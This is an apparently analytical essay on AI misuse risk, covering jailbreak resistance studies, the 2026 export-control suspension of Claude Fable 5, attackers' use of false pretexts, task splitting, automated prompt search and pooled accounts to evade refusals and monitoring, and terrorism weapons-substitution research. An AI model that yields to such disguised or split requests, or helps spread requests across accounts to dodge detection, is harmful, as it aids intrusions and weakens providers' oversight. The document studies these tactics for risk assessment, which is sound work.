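The Fable result is hard to compare with the others. AISI's figures are the time one team took to succeed, whereas Anthropic's is the total time spent by many teams that failed, and Anthropic hasn't published how skilled they were or how they divided the work. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. Still, the teams spent thousands of hours without finding one, far longer than the six or seven hours AISI reported for successful attempts. This suggests that the broad filters, which annoyed many legitimate users, also made the model considerably harder to break.

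Safeguards vary widely in strength. AISI found that basic, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break, and that the same system was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't noticeably safer. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Resistance depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into the safeguards.

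The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives a rougher measure, taken from developers' own results for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. A skilled attacker with ten attempts succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have had a just under 7% chance of success. Success rates had been falling, so these figures may overstate how vulnerable the best 2026 models are.

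The time experts take to jailbreak a model understates the difficulty for a real attacker in at least two ways. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its specialists, and its testers work by agreement with the companies, so they presumably don't have to worry about losing their accounts or being investigated by the police. AISI also warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests is not the same as risk, because the answers may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use them.

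However, attackers can automate much of the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes a session in which a system refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, then gave a recipe after the team sent it thousands of automated prompts. An attacker who automates the search needs less expert labour, but thousands of prompts on one forbidden subject are much easier to detect through account monitoring than a handful.

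Developers also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Anthropic has opened a programme for people who find possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It runs on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive security reports from outside researchers.

Finding jailbreaks early matters because many people can use one person's discovery. Once a universal jailbreak is public, the next user can find it in a few minutes of searching instead of spending hours on expert work, as in AISI's 10-minute test. The provider of a hosted model can then fix it for everyone at once, so the amount of misuse a leaked jailbreak allows depends largely on how quickly the provider hears of it.

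### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government responded to a reported jailbreak by cutting off access to the model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary with concerns that both models could be jailbroken.

On the Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the controls unprecedented. The department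 had previously held that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Amazon researchers wrote the report behind the order. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic accepts that this got past its safeguards, but classes it as a minor jailbreak that reached only the safety margin. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

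If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do (in the earlier uplift notation, *pᵣ* and *pₐ* were about equal for this task). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic made this argument to government officials before the letter arrived, but the officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. They may have feared that the same method would work on more serious requests, which Anthropic's comparison does not test. Anthropic also had a financial interest in the matter, since it was losing sales while the models were offline.

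Neither side reported that anyone had used the jailbreak to cause harm. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no report of a jailbreak leading to harm. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the model. Both officials were predicting misuse. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that the jailbreak was harmless, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days.

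The two sides also disagreed about who was to blame. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* faulted Anthropic's response to the problem, and another told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. The company had also said publicly at launch that no model could fully resist jailbreaks.

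On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well the filter blocks other techniques. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the filter probably prevents very little harm for this task. It would be more valuable if the technique could have been extended to tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

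Anthropic also accepted conditions, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was not immediately clear which changes had satisfied officials.

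Anthropic argues that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but AISI's record supports it, since AISI has found jailbreaks in every system it has tested. A government could still reasonably hold the most capable model to a higher standard, because a serious jailbreak of that model would unlock more capabilities. But it would need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from minor ones, and in June 2026 the two sides had not agreed on one. Defenders lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, while an attacker who wanted only the help described in Amazon's report could have got it from other models throughout the suspension.

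### What real attackers do

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The operators claimed to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' systems. They also split the attacks into small tasks that looked innocent on their own, then combined the results. Anthropic called this a jailbreak, but both methods relied on disguising the purpose of the requests.

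The safeguards ended the campaign only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September 2025, investigated for about ten days, and banned the accounts as it identified them. Banning accounts after a break-in limits the damage, but it may be less effective against a state-backed team, which can open new accounts, than against a novice.

Attackers like these face an easier task than AISI's red team, which tries to get reliable answers across a whole class of requests, often in biology, where safeguards are strongest. An intruder needs only enough help to get into one network, and much of that help is ordinary programming or security work. AISI suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a filter can block them without inconveniencing many people. The seven hours it spent on a biology jailbreak is therefore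 a poor guide to how long an intruder, who may need only a plausible story, would take to get useful help with a cyberattack.

Google saw APT45, a hacking group that researchers link to North Korea, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check that attack code worked. Refusals evidently didn't stop the group from working at that scale, although Google doesn't report how many requests failed. Google also found that through early 2026 attackers had made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of frontier models. They may have had little reason to seek one if models were already giving them what they needed.

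Stricter models could make false stories less useful to attackers. These stories help most when a provider tries to serve defenders and the public through the same model. Fable 5's filters block requests that are clearly about finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, whatever reason the user gives. An attacker who wants that kind of help from Fable 5 has to jailbreak it or use an account with access to Mythos.

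### Pooled and resold accounts

Google reported in May 2026 that state-backed groups and criminals were using software to get large-scale, anonymous access to the paid versions of AI models. A group Google calls UNC6201 and links to China tried to use a publicly available program that automatically registers premium accounts, gets them through the provider's verification checks and immediately cancels them. UNC5673, another group linked to China, which has mainly targeted governments in South and South-East Asia, used tools that pool accounts from several AI companies and share the cost.

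Such tools make account bans much less effective. In the earlier invented example, a user of Astra had a 32% chance of success before losing the account. If the user has five accounts and the provider can't connect them, the chance rises to 85%. Automatic registration can supply more accounts after those are banned, and free trials let attackers pass part of the cost on to the provider.

Pooling also hides individual behaviour. Suppose a provider investigates any account that sends ten suspicious requests in a week. Someone who sends 50 from one account will trigger an investigation, but if a reseller spreads those 50 evenly over 25 accounts, each account sends only two, mixed in with other customers' ordinary work. Pooling also makes it harder to detect a harmful project divided into harmless-looking requests, because no single account sends all of them.

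Google describes this activity as industrial in scale but doesn't estimate the number of accounts or customers. Even a count of pooled accounts would be a poor measure of malicious use, because many buyers only want a low price or a way around a regional block. A programmer at a Chinese-controlled company, for example, has to go through an intermediary to use Claude for routine work. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic says Chinese laboratories used for distillation also had a commercial purpose. Much of the software is freely available and has legitimate uses too, such as managing a company's own subscriptions in one place.

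These ordinary customers still help the malicious ones, because their payments keep resellers in business and their traffic provides cover. If a provider cut its prices or opened legal sales in a blocked region, many ordinary customers would probably leave the resellers, and the remaining traffic would be easier to police. But opening sales in a region would also give malicious users there easier access, and the law may not allow it.

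Disguised access also carries risks for the buyer. A reseller can read everything its customers send, which should worry spies and criminals, and it could quietly substitute a cheaper model for the one it advertised. The AI provider may also find the reseller. Google recommends that AI companies look for network signals associated with services that combine many accounts. Closing a reseller would cut off all its customers at once, though many will soon find another if these markets behave like the booter market.

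Some attackers may use real customers' accounts. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, which companies use to connect their programs to AI models. Google warns that this could have exposed many victims' access keys for AI services. A stolen key belongs to an existing customer, so checks on new accounts won't catch the thief. If the customer has been vetted for trusted access, the thief may also get capabilities that the provider withholds from the public.

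## Changing weapons: what the history of terrorism shows

An attacker who can't get useful help from any AI model may turn to another kind of attack (a weapons-domain shift). In the formula for remaining harm, *d* is the share of attackers who do so, and *h* is the relative harm of their new weapon. The record of both is longer for terrorism than for AI, because governments have been making particular kinds of attack harder since the early 1970s.

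As with other displacement, a change of weapons counts as a weapons-domain shift only if a restriction caused it. A group that drops a weapon because it couldn't get it to work doesn't qualify. A group may also develop two weapons at once from the start, and its using one is weak evidence that anyone blocked the other. An intruder who moves the same break-in from Claude to DeepSeek has changed models but is still carrying out the same attack.

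### The economics of substitution

Economists who study terrorism usually assume that a group has limited money, people and time, and uses them in whatever way best serves its goals. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to business firms. If one type of attack starts to require more of these resources, a rational group substitutes a similar type. Kidnapping can therefore become more attractive simply because hijacking now requires more resources.

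Suppose a group has 60 units of resources and wants publicity. A hijacking takes 10 units and brings 30 units of publicity, while a kidnapping takes 10 and brings 20. The group carries out six hijackings and gets 180 units of publicity. Airport screening then doubles the resources needed for a hijacking. Hijacking now brings 1.5 units of publicity per unit of resources and kidnapping brings 2, so the group switches to six kidnappings and gets 120. Even though it replaced every hijacking with a kidnapping, the group gets a third less publicity. Harm to the public may not have fallen by the same proportion, because publicity and harm are different things.

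*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which increase the resources an attack requires or lower its chance of success, from offensive ones, such as capturing a group's members. In the hijacking example, an offensive measure that eliminated half the group's resources would halve the number of attacks but give the group no reason to stop hijacking. A defensive measure against one kind of attack would give it a reason to switch to another. Restricting AI help with one kind of weapon similarly increases the resources that weapon requires relative to others.

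### Metal detectors and embassy security

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined what happened to other kinds of attack, using quarterly counts of transnational terrorism (attacks involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988.

Enders and Sandler used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each kind of attack in a quarter from the recent numbers of every kind. This lets a researcher see whether kidnappings tend to rise after hijackings fall, which would make them substitutes, or whether the two rise and fall together, which would make them complements. They then added variables that switch on when a policy begins, and estimated the effects of six policies.

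*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* found strong evidence that some types of attack are substitutes (one rises as another falls) and others are complements (they rise or fall together). After metal detectors were introduced, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade attacks (seizing a building and holding hostages) rose. Stronger embassy security reduced barricade attacks in the long run but increased assassinations, since attackers who could no longer get into the building could still shoot a diplomat on the way to work.

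Metal detectors can still count as a success despite this substitution. In an earlier analysis, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged them the most successful of four policies introduced between 1973 and 1986. But counting attacks can hide an increase in harm if terrorists replace hijackings with assassinations, because most hijackers release their hostages and assassins intend to kill. According to the NSF, the US government's science funding agency, Sandler concluded that attacking people instead of facilities may have led to fewer incidents but more harm to people.

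Later work casts doubt on part of this account. In 2005 the criminologists Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero analysed hijackings around the world and found that security policies had significantly reduced attempts by people who were not terrorists, but not attempts by terrorists. Many hijackers of the period only wanted to get to Cuba. If terrorists did not hijack fewer aircraft, they were not replacing hijackings with kidnappings, and the rise in kidnappings needs another explanation.

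The United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers, only weeks after the screening began, and quarterly data can't separate the effects of two changes in the same quarter. Total counts also don't show whether the groups that stopped hijacking were the ones that started kidnapping. Some of the growth in kidnapping may have come from new groups with no interest in aircraft, which Guerette would call replacement or ordinary growth.

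Other researchers have done little to settle the matter. Lum and colleagues (2008) reviewed the research on counterterrorism and found only a handful of reasonably rigorous evaluations, several of them by Enders and Sandler. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime prevention measures, lists airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings, but the rating doesn't cover what terrorists may have done instead.

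The attacks Enders and Sandler studied had a lot in common. A group that can hijack an aircraft already has guns, willing members and a list of demands, and can use all three in a kidnapping. Their findings, even if right about every substitution, are good evidence that groups may switch between similar attacks but much weaker evidence that a group denied a pathogen would learn to hack a power grid.

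### Aum Shinrikyo's biological and chemical programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the best-documented case of a group that worked on both biological and chemical weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed key former members for their study, *Aum Shinrikyo*. Some of these members were on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo began its biological weapons work in 1990. Although it had money, laboratories and members with scientific degrees, none of the several biological attacks it attempted over the next few years is known to have killed anyone. Its chemical programme began later and was much deadlier. Members used the nerve agent sarin to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995.

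The sequence resembles a shift from biological to chemical weapons, but no restriction seems to have caused it. The authorities did not discover the biological programme while it was under way, so they could not have blocked it. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained at the study's launch that biological work depends on practical laboratory experience, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult had good chemists but lacked the right experience in biology.

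Aum also kept pursuing biological weapons. Five days before the sarin attack in Tokyo, members attempted a biological attack on the same subway system, but it hurt no one. The cult tried to manufacture rifles too. Its record fits a group that ran several weapons programmes at once and did the most damage with the one that worked.

If a restriction had caused Aum's switch from biological to chemical weapons, the case would be evidence that determined groups turn to chemical weapons when biological ones are blocked. Even then, the restriction might have saved lives, since the sarin attacks killed about 20 people and a successful biological attack could have killed many more.

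If Aum simply failed at biology, the ordinary difficulty of making biological weapons defeated its efforts, and an AI model that refuses to help leaves that difficulty in place. A capable AI assistant might have supplied some of the knowledge the cult lacked, but not the practical laboratory skill. But Aum also shows that a group with enough money may respond to difficulty by adding a second weapon while it keeps working on the first.

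Police pressure did restrict the cult, unlike its failures with biological weapons. After a newspaper reported traces of sarin near one of its compounds in January 1995, Aum destroyed most of its stock. In March, expecting a police raid, its leaders had a small batch made in a hurry for the subway attack. The attack would probably have been worse if the cult had kept its stock and had time to prepare.

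After the raids began, members still at large attempted another chemical attack and injured an official with a parcel bomb addressed to Tokyo's governor. The parcel bomb is a plausible weapons-domain shift, because police had by then seized the cult's laboratories. It did far less harm than sarin had. The case is weak evidence about *h* because the bombers were a few fugitives from what had been an organisation with thousands of followers.

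### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Al-Qaeda ran chemical and biological weapons projects in Afghanistan from the late 1990s. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, who reviewed the biological project in 2009, found no sign that it had produced a working weapon before the 2001 invasion disrupted it. The group carried out its deadliest attacks with bombs and hijacked aircraft while the projects were still running. Its later bombings therefore don't show that it replaced a biological weapon with explosives.

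Al-Qaeda did adapt to security measures while keeping to familiar methods. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried short knives, which screening rules then allowed. After airlines tightened security, people inspired by or linked to the group bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004 and the London transport network in 2005. Trains were less well guarded than aircraft, but nobody has shown that these attackers first considered attacking aircraft.

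Islamic State got further with chemical weapons because it governed territory. Between 2014 and 2017 it held the Iraqi city of Mosul, with its laboratories and industrial supplies, and analysts recorded dozens of reports that it had used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria. In 2017 the analyst Columb Strack found that the group appeared to have abandoned production after it lost Mosul. Losing the chemical programme pushed the group back towards guns, bombs, knives and vehicles, which its fighters and followers had used from the beginning and with which they had always done most of their killing.

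A plot in Sydney went in the opposite direction, from a conventional weapon to a chemical one. In July 2017 two brothers in contact with an Islamic State operative tried to get a bomb onto an airliner in a relative's luggage. They gave up at the airport, apparently because the bag was too heavy, then began work on a chemical device. Police arrested them before they finished it. If the weight of the bag was the reason, no security measure caused the change of weapon.

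It is equally hard to say why terrorists have so rarely used chemical or biological weapons. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, government policy alone is probably not the reason. The commentary suggests that pressure on al-Qaeda may have discouraged other groups, or that most groups were never very interested or capable.

### What limits a change of weapons

Terrorists overwhelmingly use guns and explosives. The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile from news reports, lists 181,691 attacks between 1970 and 2017. They break down by main weapon as follows:

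| Main weapon | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 92,426 | 50.9% |
| Firearms | 58,524 | 32.2% |
| Incendiary weapons | 11,135 | 6.1% |
| Chemical | 321 | 0.18% |
| Biological | 35 | 0.02% |
| Radiological | 14 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0% |
| Other or unknown | 19,236 | 10.6% |

Chemical, biological and radiological weapons together account for about one terrorist attack in 500. After Aum's attacks, several American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) finds that no attack in the roughly 25 years since Aum was active came close to what these politicians and scholars had feared.

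Rare attacks can still account for much of the risk if one of them could kill millions. The attack counts show that nearly every group that carried out an attack used conventional weapons. They don't show how many groups wanted unconventional ones, because plans that failed or were abandoned mostly left no attack to record.

Skill is one reason. Expertise with explosives doesn't help much with pathogens, and Aum shows that even expertise in chemistry may not carry over to biology. A small cell may have only one or two people with technical training, so its options depend heavily on what those people know how to do.

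A group's ideology can lead it to adopt or reject particular weapons. Aum's leader was fascinated by poison gas and preached about an approaching apocalypse, and a group that expects the world to end has little reason to limit its killing. A separatist movement, by contrast, needs the support of the people it wants to govern. In 1990 the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, attacked a military camp with a toxic industrial gas when they were short of conventional weapons. They did not use gas regularly after that. Supporters might have objected to more gas attacks, and the Tigers later obtained better conventional weapons.

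The effect a group wants also narrows its choice of weapons. Hostage-takers need living hostages and someone to bargain with, and a pathogen provides neither. A group that wants to kill a particular official can do so more reliably with a gun. A group that mainly wants to frighten the public has more substitutes, because a crude chemical attack may serve almost as well as a sophisticated one.

A terrorist group has reason to keep using the weapons it knows. Its members have trained with them, its suppliers stock them, and its leaders have a fair idea of what an attack will achieve. An unfamiliar weapon may take years of work and then fail, and the police may discover the group during that time.

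These limits make some shifts much more likely than others. A group that can't make a biological weapon can easily fall back on guns and explosives, but a bomber who struggles to get explosives is unlikely to take up biology. Restricting help with the most difficult weapons should therefore mostly push people towards easier ones. This would usually mean a low *h*, since a bomb kills far fewer people than a successful biological attack might. But a bomb is also much more likely to work, so a fair estimate of *h* has to include both the difference in deaths and the difference in the chance of success.

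### Why the attacker's choices can't be fixed in advance

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced a computer-based assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by how many people terrorists might kill with them. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain step. Its 17 stages ran from the start of an attack through the choice of target and agent to the official response. Experts supplied probabilities for every branch, including the terrorists' decisions. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* notes that the tree for one agent could in theory contain 350 million paths.

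Engineers developed this approach for hazards such as reactor accidents, where reinforcing a valve does not make a pump more likely to fail. But terrorists who learn that a country has stockpiled a vaccine against one disease may choose another. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and concluded that an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed this and other problems, including mathematical errors.

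*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that terrorists can research their options before choosing one. They may learn things about a target that the government's experts don't know, so the experts' probabilities can be wrong even if defences stay the same.

Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, proposed a tree in which the defender acts first, the attacker sees this and chooses the best remaining option, and the defender then responds to the attack. A small version with invented numbers shows how this differs from fixed probabilities. The attacker has three options, and the defender can impose a restriction that cuts the chance that attack A succeeds from 20% to 4%:

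| Attack | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths | Expected deaths with A restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| B | 50% | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Without the restriction, an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible chooses A, with 100 expected deaths. With the restriction, the attacker chooses B, with 60. The restriction therefore prevents 40 expected deaths. An analyst who ignored the switch to B would credit the restriction with preventing 80.

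Suppose experts had assigned the attacker fixed probabilities of 70% for choosing A, 20% for B and 10% for C. They would have calculated 83 expected deaths without the restriction (70 + 12 + 1) and 27 with it (14 + 12 + 1). But an attacker who adapts would switch to B and cause 60 deaths, more than twice the experts' estimate of 27. The experts would also still rank A as the largest remaining risk, and might spend more money on reducing it even though the attacker had already moved to B. Parnell warns of both errors in Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*.

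The defender can still reduce deaths at the last stage, when responding to the attack. If better emergency care would halve the deaths from B, the attacker would still prefer B to the restricted A, but expected deaths would fall from 60 to 30. Without the restriction on A, the same preparation would save nobody, because the attacker would never choose B. Restricting A and preparing for B therefore save more lives together than the sum of what each would save alone.

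*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (Brown, Carlyle and Wood, 2008) gives a starker example, in which three possible attacks each do 10 units of damage. A defence that costs 2 units lowers the damage from two of them to 5 and 7 but leaves the third at 10. Before any emergency response, this defence achieves nothing, because the attacker chooses the third attack. A defence that costs 3 units lowers the damage from the three attacks to 6, 8 and 7, so the worst does 8. One that costs 5 units lowers the worst to 5. When an attacker can choose freely, the value of a defence depends on how much damage the most damaging remaining attack would do.

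In trees like these, a restriction may reduce harm less than hoped, but it can't increase harm, because the attacker was already using the most harmful option available. A shift can increase harm only if the attacker had previously passed over a more harmful option. Hijackers who wanted publicity had done so, which is why Sandler could find greater human harm after metal detectors were introduced. A group that wanted mass casualties all along would have passed over a deadlier weapon only if it had misjudged its options or had some other reason to avoid that weapon, such as cost.

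The result also depends on the attacker's skills. If the attacker in the example had only a 10% chance of succeeding with B, B would cause 12 expected deaths. A would still be the attacker's best option, because it would cause 20 expected deaths even when restricted. The restriction would then prevent 80 of the original 100 expected deaths, with no weapons-domain shift.

These models can make the attacker too clever. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model overestimates the damage an attacker can do, and they assume that attackers see every large defensive investment. Aum kept returning to biological weapons after repeated failures, which is hard to reconcile with a careful comparison of expected results. Parnell and colleagues also keep ordinary probabilities for estimating what attackers can do, how vulnerable targets are and what the consequences would be.

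Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between assigning fixed probabilities to attacks and assuming a perfectly rational attacker. The analyst simulates the attacker's decision many times, varying the assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows, to estimate the probability of each choice. The analyst then looks for the best defence, recalculating these probabilities for each defence considered. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) lists applications to piracy, roadside bombs and cybersecurity, and notes that the method takes considerable computing power.

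Such a forecast needs evidence about what attackers prefer. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures*, published by the research organisation RAND, draws this evidence from al-Qaeda's past responses to security measures, seized documents, and posts on jihadist internet forums. The past responses are the better guide, because people who discuss attacks online may never carry one out. But those responses mostly come from a group that already preferred bombs, so they are little help in predicting what someone whose first choice was a pathogen would do.

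## Whether restricting AI help in one weapons domain moves effort to another

Terrorists switched weapons long before AI models could help them. An AI restriction can cause a switch only if it makes one kind of attack harder relative to another that the same people would accept. The effect therefore depends largely on how evenly developers restrict help across weapons domains.

### How protection differs by domain

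Leading developers publish frameworks that list the capabilities they think could lead to a catastrophe and the safeguards each capability requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds that each cover both chemical and biological weapons. For a model that reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic promises filters, access controls for trusted users, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

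Anthropic rates cyber risk in two tiers under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the underlying model as Tier 1 but approaching Tier 2.

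OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) puts biological and chemical weapons in one category and cybersecurity in another. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and treats cyberattacks separately.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 | "High" and "Critical" levels | One threshold, shared with radiological and nuclear weapons |
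| Chemistry | Same thresholds as biology | Same levels as biology | Same threshold as biology |
| Cyber | Two tiers in a separate framework | Its own "High" and "Critical" levels | Its own threshold |
| Conventional explosives | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The frameworks leave out conventional explosives because they address the largest-scale harms, which a single bomb rarely causes. The companies' ordinary usage rules still forbid help with bombs, and developers train models to refuse it. In the 2026 pilot test of 27 models on terrorism-related requests, the models refused requests about explosives most often. But this protection seems to depend mainly on refusal training, which an altered copy of an open-weight model lacks.

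Developers also tighten and loosen safeguards one domain at a time. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept Fable 5's biological safeguards but relaxed the cyber filter. The filter now lets the model look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which outsiders are more likely to study. It still caught the tasks in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. Someone who turned to hacking after Fable refused to help with biology would therefore get help only from an older model.

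A domain can also be less protected than a framework suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Outside vendors vetted them, and many vendors' screening could not have stopped even a malicious novice. Anthropic says it fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to the investment platform Webull.

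### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers chemical and biological weapons that already exist and have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts such a project now needs. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. At this level, the company extends its protections to more uses of the model and promises to share the most worrying threats with policymakers. It revised the threshold in May 2026 to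 track the danger more closely, according to its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic treats its recent top models as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, but judges that none has reached CB-2. It found this judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thinks that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It applied the expanded biological safeguards to Mythos 5.1 anyway.

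Specialists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists gave it a 3, meaning that it is level with a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it a 0. The model rarely produced new ideas and sometimes made order-of-magnitude errors. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

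Restrictions at the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds would affect the choice of weapon differently. A novice at the CB-1 level who loses access to the model may be unable to continue with biology, so an easier weapon becomes more attractive. A team at the CB-2 level has money and trained scientists, and its obvious substitute for the model is a hired specialist. The restriction may delay the team for years without leading it to consider another weapon.

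The CB-2 definition compares a model's help with the help available in a world where the best models date from 2023. It therefore comes close to measuring uplift over no AI at all, and is a poor measure of marginal risk. A model could cross the threshold when another model, not covered by the restrictions, offered the same help. Restricting the first model would then push hardly anyone out of biology, because malicious actors could switch to the other.

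### Whom a restriction can divert

If a model would not have helped someone build a weapon, taking it away does not change their chance of success. The best evidence on how many novices a model would help comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence.

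The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody taught the participants laboratory technique. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

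So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35.

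These figures give a rough idea of how many people a restriction could affect. Of 100 similar novices, about seven would complete the sequence without AI. AI would add two more at the central estimate and about nine more at the top of the range. The outcome for everyone else would be the same with or without the model. These numbers overstate how close the novices would be to a weapon, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials.

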